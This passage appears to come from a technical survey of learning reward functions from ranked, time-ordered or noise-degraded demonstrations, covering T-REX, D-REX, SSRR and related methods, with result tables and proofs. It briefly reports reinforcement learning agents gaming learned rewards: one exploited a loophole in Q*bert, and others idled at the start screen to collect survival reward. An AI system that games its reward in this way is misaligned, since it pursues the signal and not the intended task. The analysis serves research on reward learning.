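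| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

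Agents trained with the time order beat the best demonstration in seven of eight cases, as did those trained with the true ranking, and in four cases they travelled farther than those trained with the true ranking. Some of these gains are unreliable. In stage 3 of HalfCheetah, the standard deviation was 57.43 with the time order and 3.84 with the true ranking, so at least some agents did much worse than the average. In stage 2 of Ant, where the true ranking had also failed, the robot hardly moved. According to the paper's text, the time order beat BCO and GAIL in every case except this one, but the paper's table shows GAIL ahead in stage 3 of Hopper, by 12.63 to 11.17.

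Brown and colleagues still used the true reward to choose the demonstrations for each stage, such as the worst nine. Only the ranking within a stage came from the order in which the agent produced them. The agent had also trained on the true reward, with PPO keeping its updates small, so a human learner may improve much less steadily.

Suppose a Breakout novice scores 5, 14, 9, 32, 30 and 28 in six successive games. Ranking the games by when they were played puts four of the 15 pairs (27%) in the wrong order. Three of these errors come from the last three games, after the novice stopped improving. A plateau is harmful because the loss still trains the network to assign a higher total reward to each later game. If the novice's skill no longer changes, the network can do this only by rewarding something else that does, such as a new habit of resting the paddle on the left.

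Exploration causes a different problem. A player who tries to send the ball behind the wall may lose several games before it works, and ranking by time places these failures above the earlier, safer games. Forgetting and fatigue are worse, because after a long break or at the end of a tiring day, most of the labels may be reversed. Time order works best for a learner who practices regularly and is far from the limit of their ability.

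### Inferring the goal from each improvement

A record of practice also contains information about *how* the learner changed. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use these changes directly. They assume that the learner estimates how well each action would work out under its current policy and then shifts toward the better actions. In their model, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto \exp\!\big(Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

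where $Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)$ is the expected return for taking action $a$ and then following the old policy, including a bonus for keeping actions varied. The number $\alpha$ sets how random the learner's choices remain. Jacq and colleagues proved that an observer who knows both policies and how the environment responds can work backwards to a reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

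The first term gives a high reward to actions that the learner now prefers. The second, in which KL measures the difference between the two policies, adds reward for actions that lead to states where the learner's behavior changed a lot. The recovered reward can differ from the true reward but has the same best policy. In a small grid world, the learner scored −19.7 before an update and 0.72 after it. From this single update, the observer recovered a reward that led to the best possible score, 5.68.

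In practice, the observer sees only states and actions, so the algorithm first estimates each policy from a recording. It then looks for one reward that fits all the updates as closely as possible, so a single bad update need not spoil the result. Jacq and colleagues also tried learners that break the model's assumption. After watching a learner that improved by random steps toward the best policy, the observer scored 3.95 against the learner's 1.76. After watching one that used Q-learning, a common algorithm, the observer scored 3.65, slightly less than the learner's 3.99.

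On simulated robots, they scaled scores so that the learner's first observed performance was 0 and its last was 1. The observer scored 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suspect the observer inferred that falling was a goal because of Hopper's many early falls. For each robot, they also chose which part of the learner's training to observe, and someone watching a person practice might not know which part to choose.

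Unlike T-REX, this approach needs the learner's actions. It also has trouble when the learner's performance plateaus. If the old and new policies are identical, the second term is zero and the reward is highest for whatever the learner does most often. A novice who is stuck is then treated as an expert, as in standard IRL.

Later methods make other assumptions about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes access to the parameters of each successive policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only states and actions, but it assumes the learning rate is small and known, and a human learner's rate is not known.

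Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied learners whose average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero. They proved that, in general, an observer can find out only which action such a learner prefers in each state. For example, if a learner picks the same action from the start, that action might be the only one that earns reward, or all the actions might earn the same reward. The observer can learn more if the learner makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, because how often it makes each mistake then indicates how much worse that action is.

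### Progress within a single attempt

Some tasks involve searching even when an expert does them. A doctor performing an ultrasound scan moves the probe around, loses the image and finds it again. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, therefore compare moments within one demonstration instead of whole attempts. They take two images from the same scan and label the later one as better. As in T-REX, the model turns the difference in reward into a probability, so a later image can have a lower reward, although the model then fits that label less well.

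The model also gives similar images similar rewards. If the probe loses its target late in one scan, the blurred image still gets a low reward because it resembles many early images from other scans. In a grid world where demonstrators had to search for the goal, the ranking method earned an average return of 7.42, compared with 3.31 for maximum entropy IRL and 2.77 for a model in which reward rises steadily with time. When demonstrators went straight to the goal, the ranking method and maximum entropy IRL did equally well.

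Burke and colleagues then recorded ten scans of a gel-filled container with a lump of putty inside to represent a tumor. In 15 trials per method, a robot using the ranking reward consistently found the lump, while one using maximum entropy IRL failed more often and tended to produce off-center images.

The tolerance for setbacks depended on how the network represented the images. In the successful versions, part of the network learned to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. This discouraged the network from relying on trivial differences. Without this constraint, the learned reward rose with time and agreed with human ratings of the images about as well as the steadily rising model did.

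## D-REX: producing the ranking by adding noise

Human judges take time and make mistakes, and sorting attempts by date works only while the learner is improving. Neither approach helps with ten old, unranked recordings of similar quality. D-REX instead has an imitation of the demonstrator play games with different numbers of random actions, and ranks those with fewer higher.

### From one clone to a hundred ranked games

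The algorithm has six steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator by training a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state.
2. Choose a series of noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, a random action replaces the clone's action with probability $\epsilon$.
3. Let the noisy clone play several times at each level and record the games.
4. Rank the recordings by noise level, with the least noisy at the top. Recordings from the same level count as equal.
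5. Run T-REX on this ranking to fit a reward network.
6. Train a new policy on the learned reward with reinforcement learning.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues cloned ten demonstrations, used noise levels of 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and recorded 20 games at each level. For each robot, they cloned a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, used 20 levels from 0 to 0.95, and recorded five runs at each. Both schedules produce 100 recordings. The Atari recordings form $10\cdot20\cdot20=4{,}000$ pairs from different noise levels, compared with 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 games. Producing more pairs takes only computing time.

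Unlike T-REX, D-REX can't use a video unless someone first recovers the demonstrator's actions, because cloning requires them. Brown and colleagues suggest imitation from observation for this, but they did not try it.

Noise helps identify the goal because it changes some features of a game more than others. In Breakout, the clone breaks a fair number of bricks, a half-random clone breaks fewer, and a random player breaks hardly any. Missing bricks are more common in the higher-ranked games, so they gain weight in the learned reward. Features that are equally common at every noise level, such as the background color, gain no weight.

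For the same reason, D-REX can learn to reward a demonstrator's consistent bad habit. If the novice always rests the paddle on the left, the clone does too, while random actions scatter the paddle across the screen. Resting on the left is then associated with low noise, so the ranking provides as much evidence for rewarding it as for rewarding cleared bricks. T-REX is more likely to avoid this mistake, because a real ranking may include a good game in which the novice dropped the habit.

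### When noise makes play worse

D-REX relies on two assumptions: the clone plays better than a random player, and more noise makes it play worse. Brown and colleagues support the second with a count of mistakes. Let $b$ be the probability that the clone picks the best action and $n$ the number of available actions. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the clone chooses, and it is wrong with probability $1-b$. With probability $\epsilon$ the action is random, and it is wrong with probability $(n-1)/n$. The expected share of suboptimal actions is therefore

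$$p=(1-\epsilon)(1-b)+\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If there are many actions, the last fraction is close to 1, and the formula simplifies to

$$p\approx(1-\epsilon)(1-b)+\epsilon=1-b(1-\epsilon).$$

The table shows the result for a clone that picks the best action 60% of the time.

| Noise level | Suboptimal share, many actions | Suboptimal share, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
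| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In the exact formula, the share of mistakes rises with noise only if $b>1/n$, that is, if the clone picks the best action more often than chance. With four actions and $b=0.2$, the clone alone makes mistakes 80% of the time and a random player only 75% of the time, so D-REX would rank the recordings in reverse order.

In long recordings, chance has little effect on the order unless the noise levels are close. Over 1,000 steps with many available actions, the clone in the table makes about 400 mistakes without noise and 550 at a noise level of 0.25, each with a standard deviation of about 16. At a level of 0.05, the expected number is 430, and a recording would contain fewer mistakes than a noise-free one about 9% of the time. For the robots, Brown and colleagues discarded every pair whose noise levels differed by less than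 0.3, which removes 85 of the 190 possible combinations of levels. They report that this made reward learning more stable.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that each state has exactly one best action, that the clone is equally reliable in every state, and that the states it visits are independent of each other. It also counts mistakes rather than points. In Breakout, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but loses a life when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

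Brown and colleagues also bound how far the noisy clone can fall short of the best policy when mistakes lead to further mistakes. This bound grows with $p$ and with the square of the game's length. But it is only an upper limit, so the fact that it rises with noise doesn't prove that the actual shortfall does too.

The better evidence comes from experiments in which Brown and colleagues measured the true returns of noisy clones for two robots and seven Atari games. As noise increased, returns fell almost steadily on average, from about the demonstrator's level to that of random play.

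In other tasks, the timing of the noise matters more than the amount. *PROF* (2025) uses noisy copies of expert trajectories to choose between reward functions written by a language model. It leaves the last step of each copy unchanged, because a random action there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

### Results on nine tasks

The table shows true returns. The D-REX figures are the best of three training runs, each averaged over 20 games or trials.

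| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
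| Q\*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the clone won by 8.6 points on average, while the agent trained on the learned reward lost by 9.5. On Hopper, GAIL scored higher than D-REX, whose scores varied widely across trials, with a standard deviation of 1,574.2.

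D-REX can work even with a poor clone, as long as the clone gets worse as noise is added. On HalfCheetah, the clone learned from one recording and scored −115.9, far below the demonstrator, yet D-REX reached 972.9, more than five times the demonstrator's return.

Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration on Atari, leaving out Q\*bert because the agent exploited a loophole there. The table confirms this figure, but results vary widely between games: +226% for Beam Rider, +85% for Enduro, +61% for Breakout, +21% for Space Invaders, +11% for Seaquest and −168% for Pong. The average falls to 2% without Beam Rider, where an agent rewarded only for surviving also scores well, and rises to 81% without Pong. Percentages make little sense for Pong because its scores can be negative. The median change is 41%, so the reported average describes a typical game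 fairly well.

The agents' worst games are stronger evidence than this average. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest, the lowest of the 20 D-REX scores was higher than the best demonstration's score. In Breakout, the agent never scored below 62, while the best demonstration scored 59. Choosing the best of three seeds favors D-REX here too, but luck within a run can't explain this.

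Automatic rankings seem to carry less information than real ones in some games. The D-REX demonstrations were better than the T-REX demonstrations in all seven Atari games, but D-REX scored lower in four of them. It scored 94.7 to T-REX's 221.3 in Breakout, and 247.9 to 586.8 in Enduro. D-REX was ahead in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The lower scores may be because the T-REX recordings came from an agent that was acquiring new skills, so their ranking included examples of improvement, while noise only shows existing skills getting worse. This explanation is untested, since the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of training pairs.

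### Ranking the games in which nothing happens

The Atari experiments also used recordings of a *no-op policy*, which does nothing at every step. For each game, Brown and colleagues recorded four 500-step stretches of this policy and ranked them below everything else, including completely random play.

They added these recordings because a few agents stayed at the start screen almost indefinitely, collecting the small positive reward that the learned function often gave for staying alive. The lowest Atari noise level is 0.02 rather than 0 because of a related problem. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one. A clone that always picks the same action in the same state may never do so, and an occasional random action restarts play.

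The no-op recordings lower the reward for an idle screen relative to other screens. Suppose the network's output for the start screen is 0. The sigmoid used before policy training turns this into a reward of 0.5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever gives a discounted return of 50. If the no-op recordings lower the output to −5, the reward per step is about 0.007 and the return from waiting forever is about 0.7. The reward never becomes negative, but almost any other screen now gives a higher one.

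Brown and colleagues present D-REX as the first method to substantially outperform a demonstrator without extra supervision. This claim needs qualifying for Atari, where someone decided that doing nothing is the worst way to play, even though nobody ranked the demonstrations. That judgment applies to every comparison between a no-op recording and another game, so it is effectively a preference label for hundreds of pairs. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it adds some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very risky situations. A robot holding a scalpel is one example.

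The judgment takes little effort and is correct for most games, so D-REX still needs far less human input than T-REX. But a user has to know when the judgment applies. The Atari experiments also relied on other human choices, such as which parts of the screen to mask.

### Equal steps or a sudden collapse

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores how far apart they are. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this discards information. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% produce the same labels as 0%, 1% and 100%, even though a clone with 1% noise plays almost as well as one with none.

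Performance also tends to fall unevenly as noise increases. Suppose one random action in a hundred is fatal and a full game lasts 1,000 steps. The chance of surviving to the end is 82% at a noise level of 0.02, 8% at 0.25 and less than 1% at 0.5. Nearly all of the drop happens at low noise, and raising the level from 0.75 to 1 has little effect.

Chen and colleagues measured such curves for five Atari games and five simulated robots, using agents from three reinforcement learning algorithms. They found that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, describes the decline well:

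$$\sigma(\epsilon)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\epsilon-x_0)}}+y_0.$$

$c$ sets the height of the drop, $k$ its direction and steepness, $x_0$ its position and $y_0$ the level of one end. The sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation in returns on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. The robot results are stronger evidence than the Atari results because they cover 20 noise levels. The Atari curves have only five points, and a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit five points closely even if the true curve has a different shape.

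To show what D-REX assumes, they prove a theorem about three recordings with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. According to the theorem, minimizing the D-REX loss puts the middle one halfway between the others, at $r_2=(r_1+r_3)/2$, whatever its noise level. The proof holds $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed. Only two terms of the loss then depend on $r_2$:

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\big)+\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(r_2-r_3)}\big).$$

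The first term pushes $r_2$ down, away from $r_1$, and the second pushes it up, away from $r_3$. They balance when the two gaps are equal. With $r_1=4$ and $r_3=0$, the sum is 0.254 at the midpoint and 0.362 at $r_2=3$, so the theorem is correct under this condition.

But the loss does not fix the end points. Evenly spaced returns of 4, 2 and 0 have a total loss of about 0.27 over the three pairs, while unevenly spaced returns of 40, 30 and 0 have a loss of about 0.00005. Larger differences always reduce the loss, so without regularization no finite returns minimize it, and the spacing depends on when and how training stops.

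The exact midpoint result doesn't extend to even spacing when there are more noise levels. With five levels and the end points fixed at 4 and 0, the loss is lowest when the returns are about 4, 3.28, 2, 0.72 and 0. These values still don't depend on the actual amounts of noise, so the main point of the objection still holds.

Moreover, the network can't assign arbitrary returns, because it has to compute them from the recordings. If games with 0% and 1% noise look alike, their snippets get conflicting labels, and the loss is lowest when their predicted returns are close. The training data therefore contain some information about how much the noise matters.

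The more practical risk arises once more noise no longer lowers performance. A robot may lie on the ground at both 75% and 100% noise. The labels still rank one recording above the other, so the network can reduce the loss by rewarding any visible difference between them, such as how much the legs twitch.

### Fitting the curve before the reward

Chen and colleagues propose a method called Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), which estimates how much each level of noise hurts. It has three phases.

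The first phase uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in place of cloning. Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a discriminator that tries to distinguish it from the demonstrator. The discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

and the function $f$ inside it can serve as a first estimate of the reward. SSRR adds noise to the AIRL policy, records its behavior, and uses $f$ to estimate the return of each recording.

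In the second phase, SSRR fits the sigmoid to these estimated returns. The estimates are erratic, and the smooth curve averages out much of the error. In the third phase, it trains a new reward network $\hat r_\theta$ to match the curve, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s,a)-\sigma(\epsilon_\tau)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\epsilon_\tau$ is the noise level of recording $\tau$. If the curve gives 800 for a recording and a snippet covers a tenth of it, the snippet's target is 80. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the finished reward.

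Unlike the T-REX loss, this loss has a numerical target, so adding a constant to every reward or doubling all of them makes the fit worse. The target comes from the AIRL estimate. Fitting a smooth curve to that estimate can remove random errors, but not an error that affects all the recordings in the same way.

AIRL's estimates are least reliable for behavior unlike that of its current policy, which is a serious weakness when the recordings range from competent to random. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during AIRL training so that the discriminator also learns from worse behavior.

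The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns for both reward-learning methods, averaged over the same five sets of recordings.

| Source of the recordings | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy clone | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Noisy clone | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
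| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The paper reports two correlations for D-REX on Hopper: 0.797 in the introduction, from AIRL recordings, and −0.023 in the results section, from a noisy clone, as in the original D-REX. The abstract's figure of about 0.75 for earlier work is consistent with 0.797. Using −0.023 instead would make the average over the three robots 0.48.

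The table also shows that the loss is only part of the explanation. On recordings from a noisy clone, SSRR and D-REX performed almost equally, and both failed on Hopper. Switching to Noisy-AIRL recordings raised the D-REX correlation on Hopper from −0.023 to 0.880, much more than switching the loss did. The loss made a large difference only on Ant, where the correlation was 0.970 for SSRR and 0.199 for D-REX on the same recordings.

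Chen and colleagues turned off the rule that ends an episode when Hopper or Ant falls. They explain that otherwise even a constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one, because longer episodes accumulate more reward.

The policies trained on these rewards followed the same pattern:

| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
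| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

D-REX again beat the demonstrations on all three robots, and SSRR beat them by much more. For both methods, Chen and colleagues picked the one of five learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward. This selection requires access to the true reward.

### Topspin on a real robot

SSRR also worked on a real robot. A person guided a Sawyer robot arm by hand through five table tennis topspin strikes that were slow and had little spin. Fully random joint speeds would not produce smooth motion, so Chen and colleagues instead added up to eight bursts of random variation to the joint speeds. They saw the strikes get clearly worse as the number of bursts grew.

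The robot trained on the SSRR reward returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator did. Chen and colleagues also report a 40% increase in topspin. They measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%. Part of that acceleration comes from gravity, which does not depend on spin, so the spin must have increased by more than 14%. An AIRL policy returned the ball more slowly than the demonstrator did.

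The SSRR policy made a successful strike 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL. The speed and spin measurements cover only ten successful strikes, so they describe how good the shot is when it works.

### Degrading the imitator instead of its actions

In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) question whether to use random actions at all. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, noise then changes almost nothing, but noise during a maneuver may ruin it. Random actions also don't produce the worst possible behavior. A HalfCheetah acting randomly stays roughly where it is and earns more reward than one that runs backward.

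S3RR trains several AIRL policies and systematically makes each one worse than the last. One version reduces the number of demonstrations from ten to six, three and one. Another shrinks the neural networks from five layers to one. The third increases a penalty on the network's weights, which forces more of them toward zero.

| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
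|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Penalty on weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Best demonstration | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |

On HalfCheetah, the penalty on weights led to a policy that scored 2.8 times as high as SSRR's and more than six times as high as the best demonstration. On Ant, all three versions scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298. Their returns are within 12 points of each other even though the correlations range from 0.741 to 0.941, so the three agents may have learned the same poor behavior. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause.

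Systematic changes don't guarantee a correct order either. With the penalty on weights, AIRL policies performed well at strengths of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10. A ranking that assumes performance falls as the penalty grows puts the random policy at 10 above the good one at 100. S3RR also has to train a separate AIRL policy for each level, whereas adding random actions to a finished policy takes almost no extra computation.

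### Long games with an opponent

Both ways of producing worse behavior start from a usable imitation, which can be hard to get in a long game. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) collected 50 human demonstrations of simulated capture the flag between teams of two boats. The humans won 47. A clone trained on the boats' individual movements won only 2 of 100 games against the same opponent. A clone that chose among ready-made maneuvers, such as attacking, guarding or retreating, won 99.

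Like T-REX, D-REX never lets the snippet labeled better start earlier than the other. This rule favors rewards that rise over time, so it can also mislabel snippets from games with an opponent, where a team can lose ground. If the team loses both games, D-REX may compare the end of the less noisy game, when the team is already behind, with the start of the noisier game, when the score is still level, and label the losing position as better.

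Crowley and colleagues compare whole games instead and discard any pair whose noise-based label contradicts the final score. They also require the reward to be higher at the last moment of a won game than at the opening, and lower at the last moment of a lost game. With the same clone, noise levels and number of pairs, their reward function's predictions were much closer to the true returns than D-REX's. Their reward rose during a game when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponent did, while the D-REX reward was too erratic to show clear gains or losses.

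This improvement requires knowing who won, information that D-REX does not need. Crowley and colleagues also kept the no-op recordings at the bottom of the ranking. Their test with real boats on the Charles River in Boston ended in one win, one loss and one tie. The boats ran the cloned policy, so it is still unknown whether an agent trained on the learned reward would play better.

### Demonstrators of unequal skill

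D-REX treats all of its demonstrations as the work of one demonstrator. If an expert and a beginner both contribute recordings, the cloned policy imitates a blend of the two, and D-REX adds noise to that policy. It doesn't use the difference in skill between them, which might have shown what good play looks like.

Pan and colleagues criticize D-REX for adding differences in quality artificially, whereas their own method, LEOS-IL, uses the differences already present in the data. They also doubt that more noise always worsens performance in complex tasks, and they object that D-REX freezes its reward function before the policy starts to explore.

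LEOS-IL begins by training a network to predict which demonstrator recorded a given state and action. Suppose 90% of the expert's actions and 10% of the beginner's are optimal, and both contribute the same number of recordings. An optimal action then comes from the expert 90% of the time, so the network's prediction also indicates whether the action is good. The method starts without these percentages, so it alternates between estimating each demonstrator's skill and using the estimates to improve its scores for individual actions.

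The recordings alone can't show which of the two groups of actions is the good one, because swapping the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" would fit them equally well. Pan and colleagues settle this by asking an expert to check five actions. In further tests on Ant, checking just one worked about as well. Like D-REX with its no-op recordings, the method depends on a very small amount of human judgment.

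The table shows the harder of the two tests, in which 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from a fully trained policy and the rest from an early version of that policy.

| Robot | Average of the data | Best rival method | LEOS-IL | Fully trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,816 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 71 | 49 | 195 | 340 |
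| Walker2d | 1,063 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

The comparison included behavioral cloning, GAIL and three methods designed for imperfect demonstrations, but not D-REX or T-REX, so the criticism of D-REX remains untested. In the easier test, where demonstrators ranged from 10% to 90% optimal, LEOS-IL also beat every method it was compared with. It did not match the fully trained policy in either test.

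In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. They keep only the rewards compatible with all of these limits. They prove that some sets of demonstrations determine the goal almost perfectly under this approach, yet lead a pairwise ranking method like T-REX or D-REX to a reward that scores the truly best policy below another by a fixed amount. Making the demonstrations more informative in their sense does not necessarily shrink this error.

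The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, and D-REX doesn't require the information in the stated limits. Kim and colleagues also describe a simpler case that no ranking can handle. Two demonstrators may be equally good overall but skilled at different parts of a task. Because neither ranks above the other, a method that learns only from strict preferences gets no label from the pair, even though it could learn something from each demonstrator that the other can't show.

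## How much a ranking reveals about the goal

In the experiments, agents trained on a reward learned from a ranking sometimes far outperformed their demonstrator and sometimes failed. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues also looked for mathematical conditions under which a ranking contains enough information about the goal. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network. In the Atari reward network, they would be the 64 numbers that the final unit combines into a reward.

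### A condition for beating the demonstrator

D-REX's Theorem 1 gives a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on the learned reward. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be a policy's discounted feature totals, $J$ its true return and $J_D$ the average true return of the demonstrations. Finally, let $e_{\max}$ be the largest difference between the learned and the true reward in any state. Then $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations' average whenever

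$$J(\pi^*)-J_D\;>\;\lVert\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi)\rVert_\infty+\frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's room for improvement. On the right, the term with the double bars is the largest difference between the two policies' totals for any single feature. The fraction allows for errors in the learned reward. At every step, that reward may be too high by $e_{\max}$ for the trained policy's state and too low by the same amount for the best policy's state. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up these errors over an endless discounted game.

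With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction equals $200\,e_{\max}$. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can return more than 100. An error of 0.001 per state lowers the return by at most 0.2, and an error of 0.1 lowers it by up to 20. Suppose the best policy returns 100 and the feature term is zero. With an error of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an improvement only over a demonstrator who averages less than 80. For the guarantee to cover a demonstrator who averages 95, the error must be below 0.025.

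Sparse rewards make the condition stricter. A Breakout player who breaks a one-point brick every 50 frames has a discounted return of about 2, so an error of 0.001 is enough to lose a tenth of it.

The feature term is a weakness of the theorem. It is small only if the trained policy already visits states much as the best policy does, so assuming a small term partly assumes what the theorem is supposed to establish. Brown and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can make the term small if the learned reward is perfect, but they don't show that a nearly correct reward is enough. The term can also be large when two policies are equally good, for example if one Breakout player clears the left side of the wall first and the other clears the right.

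A short argument avoids the feature term. Write $J_{\hat r}$ for the return under the learned reward, and suppose that training finds the best policy for that reward. Then

$$J(\pi^*)\le J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)+\frac{e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)+\frac{e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le J(\hat\pi)+\frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The trained policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most $2e_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, however differently it plays. If training ends below the best possible return under the learned reward, that shortfall adds to the bound.

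Both versions depend on the largest error in any state, including states that no recording contains, and nobody can measure this error without the true reward. A low training loss doesn't show that it is small. Suppose a reward network is correct except in one kind of state, which makes up a thousandth of the recorded frames and gets 1 point too much. The average error on the recordings is 0.001, but an agent that can stay in that state collects the extra point at every step, for a discounted total of up to 100, as much as perfect play could earn. The theorem's condition would require the demonstrator to be more than 200 points below the best policy, which is impossible on this scale.

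### Telling a poor outcome from a terrible one

A reward can also be badly wrong and still lead to perfect behavior, as long as the situation stays the same. Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a pot of boiling soup and can put it on the stove, the floor or someone's lap. An expert always chooses the stove.

| Outcome | True reward | Learned from the expert | Learned from a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
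| Stove | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lap | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The reward learned from the expert makes the expert's choice optimal, so it is a valid solution for standard IRL, even though it gives the floor and the lap the same value. D-REX's Proposition 1 uses an example of this form, with one starting state and three outcomes, to prove that such rewards exist. Brown and colleagues point out that the flaw matters when the reward has to work in a new situation. If something blocks the stove, the reward gives the robot no basis for choosing the floor over the lap.

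Ranking the three outcomes excludes this reward, because the ranking requires the floor to score strictly higher than the lap. But somebody has to record the terrible outcome first, and few people would demonstrate it. Adding noise to a clone could produce such a recording in a simulator, though not safely in a kitchen. The ranking also leaves out how much worse one outcome is than another. For example, the reward in the last column fits the ranking but makes the lap worse than the floor by the same amount as it makes the floor worse than the stove.

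### How quickly preferences remove wrong rewards

If trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the weights have to satisfy

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau_j)-\Phi(\tau_i)\big)>0,$$

where $\Phi$ is a trajectory's total of each feature. Think of the difference in totals as an arrow. The weights, which also form an arrow, must point less than 90 degrees away from it. Each preference therefore leaves a half-space of possible weights and removes the other half.

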